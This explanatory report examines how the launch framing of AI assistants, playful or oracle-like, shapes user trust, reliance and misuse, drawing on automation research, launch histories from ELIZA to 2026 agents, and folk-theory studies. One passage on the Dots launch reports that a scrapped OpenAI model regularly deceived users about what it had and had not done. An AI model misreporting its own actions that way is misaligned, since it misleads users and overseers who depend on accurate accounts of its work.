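# How the Launch Framing of AI Assistants Shapes Lasting User Trust and Misuse

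## What is launch framing, and when is trust in an AI assistant misplaced?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Most people hear about an assistant before they use it, through its name, a launch post, a demonstration video or a news story, and then a welcome screen suggests what they might ask. Launch framing is whatever people hear or see about a system before they first use it. Researchers in psychology and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked whether such descriptions lead people to trust a machine more or less than it deserves.

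Suppose a company introduces the same assistant to two groups of people. It tells one group that the assistant is a witty companion, still experimental, and good for banter and odd ideas, which is a playful framing. It tells the other group that the assistant is an expert on every subject, which is an oracle framing. A person from each group then asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and both get the same confident, wrong answer. Perhaps the person who expected an expert acts on it, while the person who expected a joker looks it up. But people may also be less careful with an assistant they like, and someone who expected an expert may be so put off by the first visible mistake that they ignore the correct answers too. People may also behave differently in the third month than in the first minute.

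Launch framing is easy to confuse with an assistant's persona, the character it displays during use, but a company can advertise a serious research tool that jokes constantly. The experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested persona, because it varied the assistant's warmth within the conversation. Launch framing is also separate from the assistant's actual ability. A slogan does not make an assistant right more often, and ability can also change after launch. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that companies change the underlying model without users noticing, so a description that was fair at launch may be out of date within months.

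People also come with general attitudes to AI, such as enthusiasm or alarm picked up from the surrounding culture, but these seem to predict behaviour poorly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, a person's general propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on an AI's help. To isolate the effect of launch framing, an experimenter has to give everyone the same assistant and randomly assign which description each person reads.

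### Trust and reliance

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when they can't be sure it will and stand to lose something if it doesn't. Reliance is behaviour, which with an AI assistant means accepting an answer, checking it or rejecting it.

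Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. They wrote that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Another may doubt the controller but hand over control anyway because they doubt their own skill more.

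Studies of AI users have found links between reported trust and behavior that range from moderate to almost none. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire tended to follow the AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in advice-following unexplained. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much they said they trusted a chatbot's answers and how much they said they double-checked them.

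These results conflict less than they seem to. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, which could easily hide a weak link between them. The checking was also self-reported, and some people may check out of habit even when they trust the source. Trust and reliance diverged even more in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a think-aloud and interview study. Its students placed little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily, partly because social barriers made it harder to consult human experts.

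In *Personalized to Persuade*, trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted whether people relied on the AI after the conversation. That experiment dealt with persona, but if the pattern also holds for descriptions, calling an assistant an expert should affect reliance more than calling it fun.

Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how often it is right, though Lee and See applied the word to trust itself. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured overreliance, underreliance or both, and they warn against using agreement with the AI as a substitute for these measures. Someone who always follows an excellent system will score well on agreement even if they exercise no judgement.

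Lee and See also asked how specific a person's trust is, meaning whether it applies to particular functions and situations or to the system as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", because a system that does very well on hard tests can fail at some basic tasks. Oracle framing, such as "an expert on everything", invites people to trust a system equally on every task, which is the kind of trust least suited to a system with such uneven abilities.

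### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate is 100 percent for both right and wrong answers, so the difference is zero. Ben accepts 78 of the right answers (97.5 percent) and 5 of the wrong ones (25 percent), a difference of 72.5 percentage points. Ben still overrelies five times and underrelies twice, but unlike Ana, he is telling right answers from wrong ones.

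Carl has heard that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, so he accepts 80 answers at random. On average, 64 of those are right and 16 are wrong. Dora rejects every answer.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Rate for right answers | Rate for wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Ben | 78 | 5 | 97.5% | 25% | 72.5 points |
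| Carl | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Carl avoids only four of Ana's errors and rejects 16 correct answers in the process, even though his overall acceptance rate exactly matches the assistant's accuracy, which makes his calibration perfect on the crudest measure. Dora avoids every error, so a test that counted only the errors people caught would rank her first. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends also scoring the correct answers that people reject.

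That paper treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, from the criterion, which is how readily they accept answers in general. Sensitivity is d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers), where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Ben's d′ is 1.96 − (−0.67), or about 2.6, and Carl's is zero. On this view, overreliance is having a criterion too lenient for the stakes, so Ana's policy would be sensible for film trivia but reckless for medicines.

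A launch description cannot identify which particular answers are wrong, so it can most easily shift a user's criterion. Suppose a slogan leads Ben to accept all 80 right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. His agreement with the assistant rises from 83 answers to 92, but the difference between his acceptance rates for right and wrong answers falls from 72.5 percentage points to 40. A study that recorded only agreement would show greater reliance, but not whether it was warranted. A description that named a weak spot, such as recent news, might instead improve his sensitivity, because he would know where to look for errors.

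Real people fall well short of Ben. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and judging whether headlines were true. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. The AI contradicted people correctly in 21 percent of all cases and incorrectly in 13 percent, so for every 100 cases people passed up about 14 right answers and switched to about 3 wrong ones.

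Underreliance was by far the more common failure there, which suggests that people don't simply believe machines. But these people had opinions of their own to defend. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that researchers count in studies of this type: a person keeps or drops a right first decision when the advice is wrong, or keeps or drops a wrong one when the advice is right. All four require a first decision, which someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug often hasn't made.

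### Two meanings of misuse

In research on automation, "misuse" usually means an honest mistake rather than the wrongdoing it suggests in everyday speech. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the word for overreliance, or relying on a machine beyond its competence. They distinguished it from disuse, or failing to use automation that could have helped, which commonly follows a run of false alarms. Lee and See give cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

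Parasuraman and Riley had a further category, abuse, in which designers automate a function and managers install the result without due regard for how it affects the people working with it. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A misleading launch seems similar because it is also a company's action that may lead users into error, but Parasuraman and Riley were writing about the division of work between people and machines, not about advertising.

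Writers on AI safety more often use "misuse" to mean deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers crime, manipulation and cyberattacks under malicious use, and separately discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Deliberate misuse also includes baiting an assistant into offensive behaviour, as Twitter users did with Microsoft's playful chatbot Tay in 2016.

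Overreliance and deliberate misuse need different explanations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, resulting from a mismatch between what people expect of a system and what it can do. Planning a cyberattack, by contrast, is intentional. If a launch encourages deliberate harm, it must do so in another way, perhaps by suggesting that users are expected to break the rules.

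### The pictures people form

A description can affect later behaviour only by shaping a person's mental model, which is their working picture of what a system does and how it will behave. One respondent in Pyae's survey called the chatbot "my secretary who knows everything", and another called it "a decent but dumb and silly machine". These answers closely match the oracle and playful framings. The two respondents would probably treat a surprising answer differently, though the survey did not test this.

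A folk theory is an informal explanation, often partly wrong, that people use to make sense of a system they cannot inspect. For example, someone might think that an assistant looks up every reply in an encyclopedia, and conclude that a detailed reply must come from a detailed entry. They would then use this mistaken theory to decide when to stop checking the assistant's replies.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Fabes and colleagues summarise a theory by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo that people do this more when ideas about humans come readily to mind, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they lack company. A human name or a promise of friendship at launch could plausibly bring ideas about humans to mind.

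Launch framing may matter less than it appears to if trust comes mostly from the conversation itself. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) argues that people infer competence from fluent, polite, human-like conversation, whether or not the chatbot has demonstrated any. The paper draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, but its account is the main alternative to launch framing as an explanation of misplaced trust.

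### From a description to harm

The worry that a launch can do lasting damage rests on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the launch description changes what users expect of the assistant, those expectations change how they rely on it, the change lasts, and it causes harm.

It is fairly plausible that descriptions change expectations, because a new user has no track record to go on, only a statement of what the system is for. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose started out with high trust in that purpose. Hearsay can also change expectations. False alarms normally slow people's responses to warnings, but in another study, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowing.

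The effect of expectations on reliance is harder to predict, including whether they increase or reduce it. High expectations may lead people to judge an assistant more favourably (assimilation) or make its shortcomings stand out (contrast). Lee and See report that people who expect a machine to perform perfectly may stop using it when they discover that it is imperfect. An oracle framing could therefore lead people to rely on an assistant too much before its first obvious error and too little afterwards.

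The same review gives mixed evidence on whether the change lasts. After a fault, trust in a machine drops, and the effect then fades exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. An equation of this form explained between 60 and 86 percent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. If first impressions fade the same way, a slogan's effect should wear off fairly soon with daily use.

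But trust also reinforces itself. People who distrust a system don't use it, so they never find out that it works. People who trust it heavily may monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Small differences in first impressions can therefore lead to large differences in trust. Much of this evidence comes from simulated industrial plants, where a fault eventually shows on a gauge. With an assistant, trust depends heavily on whether users discover errors at all. Someone given the wrong opening time will find out on reaching a locked door, but may never notice a wrong date in an essay. Records of real conversations help only partly because, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they show what users type next but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide.

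Harm is the best documented of the four, at least for overreliance in general. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up, and they warn of developers who release AI-written code with serious security holes. They also had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, and found that incidents involving overreliance became more frequent between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. They did not ask what the people involved had heard about the system before using it, so we can't tell how much of the harm began with the launch.

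## How have AI assistants been introduced to the public?

Makers publish their launch announcements and reporters report what executives say on stage, so it is fairly easy to find out what people could have heard about an assistant before using it. The record runs from a 1966 technical article to the personal agents of 2026, which answer questions and also carry out tasks in other apps and websites.

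### A therapist and two voice assistants

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published his description of ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, in January 1966. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the rest into a stock phrase. A user who typed that they were unhappy might get a question about how long they had been unhappy.

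Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist because a therapist can ask simple questions without seeming ignorant. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The role therefore hid many of the program's limitations, and Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

Apple announced Siri on 4 October 2011 as an assistant that gets things done when you ask. When the executive Scott Forstall asked it on stage who it was, it replied that it was "a humble personal assistant". Apple's writers had also given it jokes, including answers to questions about the meaning of life. Amazon introduced Alexa, the voice of its Echo speaker, on 6 November 2014. Alexa offered music, news, weather and facts, and told jokes on request. Both were practical products with jokes added, so their framing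 was only mildly playful compared with Microsoft's framing of Tay.

### ChatGPT and its first rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) wrote that it wanted "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

The sample conversations in the launch post were more flattering. In one, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, then offers to pretend and imagines his surprise at skyscrapers and smartphones. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, accepts the false premise. The comparison made ChatGPT look both careful with facts and fun to talk to.

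In another sample, about faulty code, ChatGPT asks for more context before it tries to answer. But further down the same page, OpenAI admitted that its models usually guess what an ambiguous question means instead of asking. A reader who looked only at the samples would have got the wrong idea about how ChatGPT usually handles ambiguity.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Google called Bard experimental and presented it as both a creative outlet and a way to learn. Microsoft called Bing a "copilot for the web", a name that implies a human is still in control, unlike Tesla's Autopilot. But people go to a search engine for facts, so putting the chatbot in one may have undermined the modesty of the name. In March, Microsoft let users choose between creative, balanced and precise replies,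 which gave them some control over how playful the chatbot was.

### Film characters and PhDs

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice on 13 May 2024. The model laughed, sang and told a bedtime story with as much drama as the presenters asked for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it felt like AI from the movies and posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI assistant.

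OpenAI pitched GPT-5 very differently at its launch on 7 August 2025. Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic. No major launch has come much closer to a pure oracle framing, yet OpenAI released optional personalities for ChatGPT at the same time, including a "Cynic" and a "Nerd".

OpenAI went further on 3 September 2026, when it introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. Five days later Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means behaving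 as people intend.

### The personal agents of 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent "actually does the work" instead of only answering questions. Meta also promised "no learning curve" and compared talking to Muse with messaging another person. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can name their agent and give it an avatar. This friendly, easy-going framing also presents the agent as competent, and people told there is nothing to learn have little reason to read about its limits.

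Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he expected Muse to grow into a "personal superintelligence" for billions of people, according to Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). At the same event, Meta promoted a smartwatch that let people see and interact with their animated agent.

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, followed on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described agents "built to handle everything", and its preview picture showed four plush characters. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that on stage Altman compared handing work to a dot with delegating to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". He also said that Dots took their inspiration from "the cool versions of what we all watched in movies growing up". Altman had made similar comparisons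 at the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4o. A scriptwriter decides when a film assistant succeeds, so users cannot learn from the film comparison how often a real one fails.

OpenAI first sold Dots to businesses and to subscribers on its expensive plans. When it opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* used more domestic examples, such as spotting a rise in an internet bill or requesting a refund on a television that had dropped in price. The characters were now fuzzy and stood on a pastel background. People who started in December may therefore have first seen Dots presented as a helpful bargain hunter, while those who started in September may have seen them presented as a chief of staff. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the description, since they also differ in what they pay and probably in occupation.

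### Where the warnings stood

All these makers published some caution or assurance, though not always where a new user would see it.

| Launch | Caution or assurance | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 1966 | The program matches keywords and rearranges sentences | Weizenbaum's technical article |
| Siri, 2011 | "Beta", meaning unfinished | Label in Apple's announcement |
| Alexa, 2014 | A button turns the microphones off | Description of the speaker |
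| ChatGPT, 2022 | Answers can sound plausible but be wrong | Launch post, after the first sample and the training methods; also the start screen |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Surprises and mistakes are possible | Welcome text in the chat window |
| Bard, 2023 | It may give inaccurate or offensive information | Under the text box |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Audio brings new risks | Late in the launch post |
| GPT-5, 2025 | It does not replace a medical professional | The part of the launch post about health |
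| Muse, 2026 | Each person decides how much access it gets | Summary at the top of the launch post |
| Dots, 2026 | "You're always in control" | Fourth main heading of the launch post |

Weizenbaum was the bluntest, opening his article by arguing that a program stops seeming magical once someone explains how it works. However, people using his program would not necessarily have read the article. OpenAI's list of ChatGPT's limitations was also frank. It warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", of replies that changed when users slightly reworded a prompt, and of a model that would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Microsoft and Google put shorter warnings where people typed, though users may not have heeded them.

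The most prominent messages for the 2026 agents are about who is in control, whereas the warnings for ChatGPT, Bing and Bard were about wrong answers. Control matters more once an assistant can spend money or send email. But users cannot judge how much to rely on an agent just from knowing that they can limit its access. They also need to know how often it makes mistakes with the access it has.

Some of the detail was also on other pages. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a second post on launch day, described the checks on a dot's actions. An OpenAI business page disclosed that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework for dangerous capabilities. That disclosure and a description of the added protections came shortly before an invitation to start using the model. Android Authority reported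 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged on a press call that more capable models are becoming harder to monitor. Brockman told reporters that, in his personal view, AGI had arrived. A user who saw only the greeting about the AGI era would have missed the caution.

It makes more sense to ask how much of each message a launch contains, and which of them a given person noticed, than to sort launches into playful ones and oracle ones. The two framings can occur together. Dots rank high on both, with plush characters and a promise to handle everything. ChatGPT's launch was moderately playful, made moderate claims about ability and was unusually open about faults.

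### What makers do not control

Many people never see an assistant's launch post. They heard about ChatGPT from friends, social media and the news. On the day of release, VentureBeat quoted Altman's warning that the system had "a lot of limitations" and reported that a user had already got it to write about the health benefits of eating crushed glass. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described "an avalanche of tweets" that were entertaining and sometimes troubling. These posts gave ChatGPT a playful framing that OpenAI did not write.

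OpenAI told its staff not to treat the release of ChatGPT as a product launch, according to an essay excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. The essay, from the release's third anniversary, credits ChatGPT with making the "oracular chatbot" the main way people use language models. If that is right, the modest introduction did not keep people from treating ChatGPT as an oracle, but the essay was written in hindsight and does not measure what users believed at the time.

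Two news stories presented Google's Bard and Bing's chatbot very differently from how the companies described them. Within two days of Bard's launch, Reuters reported that Google's own advertisement showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Many people probably learned of Bing's chatbot from Kevin Roose's *New York Times* account of a long conversation in which it declared its love for him.

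News accounts of the Dots announcement differed widely. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) led with the competition with Muse and quoted Altman calling Dots "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined". The Associated Press article *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) highlighted Altman's silence in its headline and noted that on stage he did not mention a model the company had scrapped the day before. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) carried the summary "Sure, seems safe."

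Altman and other executives did take pains that day to reassure users that Dots ran on an older, better-behaved model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That model's intended successor, which was scrapped, had regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. People who watched only the keynote heard about a helper that "always has your back" and had to read the news to learn about the deception.

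Journalists can also make a claim sound grander. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) summed up Zuckerberg's vision as a future in which everyone has an "all-knowing AI agent". The phrase, which is the plainest oracle language in the record, is the newspaper's paraphrase. The first headline about Muse, ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), was close to Meta's own message. Sixteen days later, ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) led with experts' concerns about privacy.

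### The pictures people ended up with

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how the public pictures AI. The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 a month, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" and then answered questions about their trust in AI and willingness to use it. After removing unusable answers, including ones that looked AI-written, the researchers had about 11,800 metaphors.

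Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. They called these the dominant metaphors.

| Share of responses | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| 10% each | Tool; brain |
| 9% | Search engine |
| 8% each | Assistant; robot |
| 7% | Computer |
| 5% each | Library; shaper of the future |
| 4% each | Genie; mirror; child |
| 3% each | Synthesizer (something that combines elements into new work); teacher |
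| 2% each | Friend; lifeform; animal; unexplored realm |
| 1% each | God; folklore character |
| 0.5% | Thief |

Only 1 percent compared AI to a god, the strongest form of the view of AI as an oracle, though comparisons to a library, a teacher or a genie come close. No cluster corresponds to a toy or an entertainer. The closest to playful are probably the friend and the animal, which people often meant as a pet.

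The researchers measured human-likeness by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". The score is log(P(he or she) / P(it)), and a metaphor counts as human-like if its score is above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". They measured warmth and competence by how close each metaphor's meaning was to lists of words for warmth or coldness and for competence or incompetence.

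Over the period, perceived human-likeness rose by 34 percent and perceived warmth by 41 percent, while perceived competence fell by 8 percent. People more often compared AI to a teacher, friend, assistant or god, and less often to a computer or search engine. The fall in perceived competence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply absorb makers' claims, since the companies were advertising ever more capable models at the time.

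People whose metaphors for AI suggested more warmth and competence reported more trust. Those who described AI as a "god" or a "brain" tended to trust it more, and those who described it as a "thief" tended to trust it less. Demographics and frequency of AI use explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 percent. Answering the metaphor question first may have influenced people's answers about trust, and the survey did not measure reliance.

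Cheng and colleagues state that they cannot infer causes from these data. Different people answered each month, so the survey does not track how any one person's view formed after they heard about an assistant. Trusting AI could lead someone to call it a friend just as easily as calling it a friend could lead them to trust it. The survey also began after ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard were public, so it has no data from before those launches. Technical problems stopped data collection from May to July 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice, leaving only one month of data after that launch. Nobody can therefore use the survey to tell which launch produced which belief.

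## How do people form theories about feeds, voice assistants and chatbots?

The metaphor survey by Cheng and colleagues recorded what people thought AI was like, but not how they formed those views. Other researchers have interviewed people about how they make sense of Facebook's feed, Siri and ChatGPT. These interviews give some idea of how much a first description matters compared with what people later see for themselves.

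A wrong folk theory can still be useful. *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, an article in Quartz, describes a 1986 study of how people think home thermostats work. Some people correctly think the thermostat is a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others think it is a valve, and that a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. Someone who believes this will turn the dial far up in a cold room. The room warms no faster, but it does get warm, so the person has no reason to doubt the theory.

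### From a first description to a working theory

People typically base their first folk theory about a piece of software on a description or an analogy. They then try the software, and when something eventually surprises them, they either repair the theory or replace it.

Suppose Eve hears a chatbot described as a search engine that talks, and concludes that every answer comes from a web page. She asks it about capital cities, and the answers are right. Then she asks for articles about her grandfather's village and gets five titles, two of them for articles that don't exist. She could keep her theory but decide that the search goes wrong on obscure subjects, in which case she will check answers about those and go on trusting the rest. Or she could decide instead that the chatbot makes up plausible titles, and check every title it gives her.

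Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, found that people in focus groups formed theories about chatbots in similar ways. Participants interpreted terms such as "machine learning", compared chatbots to familiar objects, and drew conclusions from using them. Their theories then shaped how they used the chatbots. The terms matter most for launch framing, because makers and journalists supply them. Someone who hears "learning" might reasonably conclude that a chatbot learns from every conversation, although the underlying model normally stays the same while people use it.

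The most detailed evidence on where people get their information concerns social media. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned, such as likes or comments, on a card. The participant then arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform decided who would see their posts. Finally, the interviewers offered cards with factors from earlier research to see whether the participant would change the arrangement.

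Eighty-nine percent of participants drew on the platform itself, for example by noticing which friends kept appearing. Half combined this with outside sources, mainly friends and the media. One participant noticed that strangers' posts appeared after a friend commented on them, but was convinced only when a boyfriend who had read about it on Reddit said the same. People who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, and those who relied only on outside sources all had below-average skills. But judging by the percentages, only about three people relied on outside sources alone.

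First descriptions may matter more than these figures suggest, because the figures depend on users' memories. Someone who saw an advertisement years ago may have forgotten it and sincerely report working everything out alone. The sample also happened to include no brand-new users, who would remember best. Their absence matters because, as DeVito and colleagues note, cognitive science research suggests that people can correct a wrong first theory of a system only for a limited time.

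Even so, the researchers judged 61 percent of the theories to be malleable. One participant, who claimed to understand only 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in their theory when offered new cards. Another 29 percent held rigid theories, built mostly from their own observations and inferences. If assistants are similar, a theory someone picks up from a launch may be easier to change than one they built from experience. But accepting a card from an interviewer is easy, so the exercise may exaggerate how readily people change their minds.

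Even an accurate theory can go out of date. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) argues that users must keep re-evaluating their theories because platforms constantly change.

### A feed without a description, and a description without a feed

Many Facebook users once didn't know that Facebook filtered their feeds. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, asked 40 users to imagine that a friend had posted something publicly and to say whether the post would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five (62.5 percent), unaware of the filtering, were sure it would. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

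The participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feeds used the site more actively than the others, but they had not been on it noticeably longer and did not have noticeably more friends there. They visited about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest, and all of them had tried to adjust what their feed showed. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post reached. Only three people had learned of it from others or from the news.

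People who didn't know that the feed left out some posts sometimes blamed their friends for the gaps. Seven had assumed that friends they never saw in their feed did not post. One had wrongly concluded that she and a friend were not close, because the friend's posts never appeared.

The researchers then showed participants all of their friends' posts beside the ones Facebook had shown them. Nineteen of the 40 were dissatisfied or even angry, and one compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*. The anger often faded as they read the hidden posts, many of which did not interest them. By the end, 21 had come to appreciate the filter. On average, participants wanted to hide or restore only 17 percent of the posts, though they wanted to change how prominently 43 percent of their friends appeared.

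Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for instance by sorting posts by date or being choosier about which posts they liked. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. A late explanation seems to have changed what people did more than how satisfied they were. However, the study had no comparison group, and the email gave examples of changes people might have made, which could have prompted some of the answers.

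People who know that a filter exists still disagree about how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) reports ten folk theories from 40 Facebook users. Some thought Facebook favoured the friends they interacted with, while others thought the selection was random. French and Hancock (2017) also found variety in larger samples. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, they gathered metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, then grouped such metaphors into fewer underlying theories in two further samples of about 1,500 each.

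Twitter users had the opposite experience in February 2016, when they read about a feed that none of them had used. BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would rank tweets by relevance instead of showing them in order of time. Twitter had not announced the change, but the rumour set off a protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 of the tweets, classified about 10,000 by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

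In the hand-classified set, 68 percent of the tweets were negative and fewer than 1 percent were positive. Only 23 percent expressed any theory of what the algorithm would do. About seven in ten of those theories were vague, such as the idea that algorithms spoil things. The others included a basis for the ranking, such as popularity or Twitter's commercial interests. In about 12 percent of the reactions, people complained that Twitter was copying Facebook, so some people were using a familiar product to picture an unfamiliar one. People with more specific theories tended to make more specific objections, for example that the change would ruin live commentary on sport.

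Most of these people seem to have formed an attitude to the new feed from the news report well before they had any sense of how it would work. But a tweet left little room to explain that, and people who liked the idea were unlikely to use a hashtag announcing Twitter's death. The researchers searched for hashtags that praised Twitter and found little sign of support, but they couldn't tell what people who stayed silent thought. They also didn't track whether the protesters used Twitter any less afterwards.

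### Jokes and the voice assistants

The closest evidence on playful framing comes from *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016). Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people who had regularly used a voice assistant for at least a month. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana, including two who used both Siri and Google Now.

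All but one of the participants began by playing with the assistant. They looked for "Easter eggs", humorous replies that designers had written for particular phrases. One father and his children asked Siri what the fox says, a question from a pop song. Participants played partly to find out what the assistant could do, which half of them said they still did not know. For most, play led to longer-term use. One man thought of Siri as a toy until he tried using it to add something to his calendar, which worked, and he kept doing it.

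But the jokes also raised expectations. A person who makes a well-timed joke usually understands much else, while an assistant can deliver a scripted one by doing little more than recognising a phrase. Luger and Sellen suggest that the humour implied social intelligence that the assistants did not have. One woman was surprised that Siri struggled with her ordinary requests, because "she nailed the jokes". Another had largely given up on Siri but swore that it had once answered her sarcasm with sarcasm.

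Once the playful stage was over, people became less forgiving. Most made up their minds about the assistant after an important task failed between two and six times. One woman remembered thinking, "No, you're always going to be rubbish." People then used the assistant only for simple jobs such as checking the weather and setting reminders. One man gave up trying to book cinema tickets. Others would not let it place a call in case it rang the wrong person, and even the two most committed users checked the screen before sending a message.

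People who knew less about technology tended to start with higher expectations. They were more likely to call Siri "he" or "she" and to blame themselves when it failed. More technical users expected less, put up with failures and tried different wordings. The one participant who didn't start by playing with the assistant was also unusually forgiving. He was an adviser who had bought an iPhone to find ways it could help his clients with health problems.

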